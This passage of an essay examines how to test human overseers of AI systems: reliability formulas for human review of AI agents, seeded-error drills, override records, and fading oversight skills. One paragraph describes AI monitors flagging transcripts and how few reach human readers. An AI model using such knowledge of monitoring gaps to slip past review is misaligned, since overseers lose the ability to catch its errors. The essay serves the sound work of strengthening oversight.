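Each extra layer also fails some competent people. If each layer passes a competent person 90% of the time and the errors are independent, only 66% (0.9⁴) of competent people pass all four. Two of the layers also rely partly on self-report. An employer might therefore do better to use the questionnaires to guide training and make only the practical challenge compulsory.

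Evidence supports some of the components, but nobody has tested the whole battery or its pass marks. Verí acknowledges this and suggests checking its results against samples of people's completed work 30 and 60 days later, which would be a much better criterion than another test on the same day.

### READY and the missing pass mark

A pass mark should depend on what the overseers' work has to achieve. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, offer a way to calculate one, although their aim was to assess AI agents. Their framework asks how much human review an agent needs before the agent and its reviewers together reach a target reliability:

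reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of cases the agent handles alone, a is its accuracy on those cases, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right.

The researchers ran 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audit cases, answering questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a CT scan. Cases in which a system reported low confidence would go to a clinician. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off on half the cases and tested it on the other half. The benefits agency should do the same when it sets a pass mark for its interview. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone (72.8% and 72.5%). But to meet a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39% of cases to review and Sonnet 5 only 30%, because Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted its mistakes.

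No clinician reviewed any of these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that review would succeed 90% of the time, and they acknowledge how much their results depend on that assumption. They calculate the lowest success rate at which each arrangement would still qualify, which is about 81% for GPT-5.4 and 68% for Sonnet 5. If reviewers were right only 70% of the time, the GPT-5.4 arrangement would reach roughly 0.61 × 0.78 + 0.39 × 0.70 = 0.75, just short of the target.

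A hospital could measure h with a seeded-error test and compare it with the required figure. The test would have to use cases the agent was unsure about, since these are probably harder than average. The standard would also apply to the reviewers as a group, so strong reviewers' results could mask those of a few weak ones, and the hospital would still need a minimum for each person.

### Drills and override records for organisations

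An organisation can take a similar test. Someone would send the benefits office a wrongful refusal without warning and record what happened to it, instead of having the office show an auditor its policy on such refusals.

Suppose caseworkers notice 80% of the planted refusals, supervisors approve 90% of the resulting overrides, and 70% of those take effect before the letter goes out. The office then stops 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 50%, of the errors. Training caseworkers to notice every planted refusal would raise this only to 63%, while making every approved override take effect in time would raise it to 72%. Testing the caseworkers alone wouldn't reveal that difference. The office could also run a drill in which it tells a team one morning to suspend the system, times how long that takes, and checks whether staff can handle the day's files without it.

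Between drills, the auditor can use records of real decisions. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns of "fictional human oversight", which keeps up the appearance of control without the substance. It suggests looking at the quality of overrides, how often staff escalate cases, near-miss reports, and whether reviewers could change outcomes. The quality of overrides matters more than their number, because an office could meet a quota by overriding sound recommendations. The expert who rechecks approved refusals should therefore recheck some overrides too.

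Where AI does the first round of review, the drill has to begin before that round. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, of which staff read about 50. Handing a flawed transcript to one of those readers would test the reader's judgment, but not whether the transcript would have reached a person in the first place. The second question seems more pressing when people read about one flagged transcript in 2,000.

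### When people recognise the drill

Drills overstate readiness if staff can spot them. Suppose caseworkers catch half of all real errors. In a drill, they recognise 30% of the planted files, perhaps because the invented applicants have no history with the office, and catch every error in those. If they catch half the errors in the rest, their measured catch rate is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%.

Planted cases would be harder to recognise if they were altered copies of old files, with new names and dates, than if they were invented. The office could also ask caseworkers to mark any file they suspect is a test, then compare how often they caught the errors in planted files they had marked and in those they hadn't. It should change the errors often, because caseworkers talk to each other about their files.

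The office should tell staff that drills happen, but not when. Staff who discovered a secret programme would have good reason to feel spied on. Announcing the drills may make everyone more careful, in which case the office should keep running them. If it drills for one month before an audit and then stops, staff will be less careful afterwards than they were when the office measured them.

### Skills that fade between tests

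A good result also goes out of date. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that people stay competent to oversee AI through practice, but AI now does the work that used to provide that practice. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may become worse at noticing what is missing from one. The article calls for rules that require overseers to demonstrate that they can override the system, and for regular practice without AI, much as pilots must sometimes fly without autopilot.

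This is plausible, but the article is an opinion piece and gives no data on how fast oversight skills fade. Without such data, an office can't know whether to retest people every three months or every three years. It could find out by retesting caseworkers at set intervals and randomly assigning some to spend a day a month deciding claims without the system. If only those who practise keep their catch rates, the office will know how fast the skill fades and whether the practice is worth the time.

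The office should look for the decline in group averages. If a caseworker's true catch rate falls from 80% to 70%, and she is tested on 40 seeded errors each time, the standard error of the difference between her two results is almost ten points, about as large as the decline. For the average of 100 caseworkers, the standard error is about one point, ignoring differences in how fast individuals lose the skill. An office could therefore detect a decline across its staff well before it could identify which caseworkers were getting worse.

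After an update, the system may stop misreading fortnightly payslips and start misjudging shared tenancies. A caseworker who has learned to look for the old mistake may miss the new one. A major update is therefore a reason to retest people, even if they passed the month before, using errors collected from the new version.
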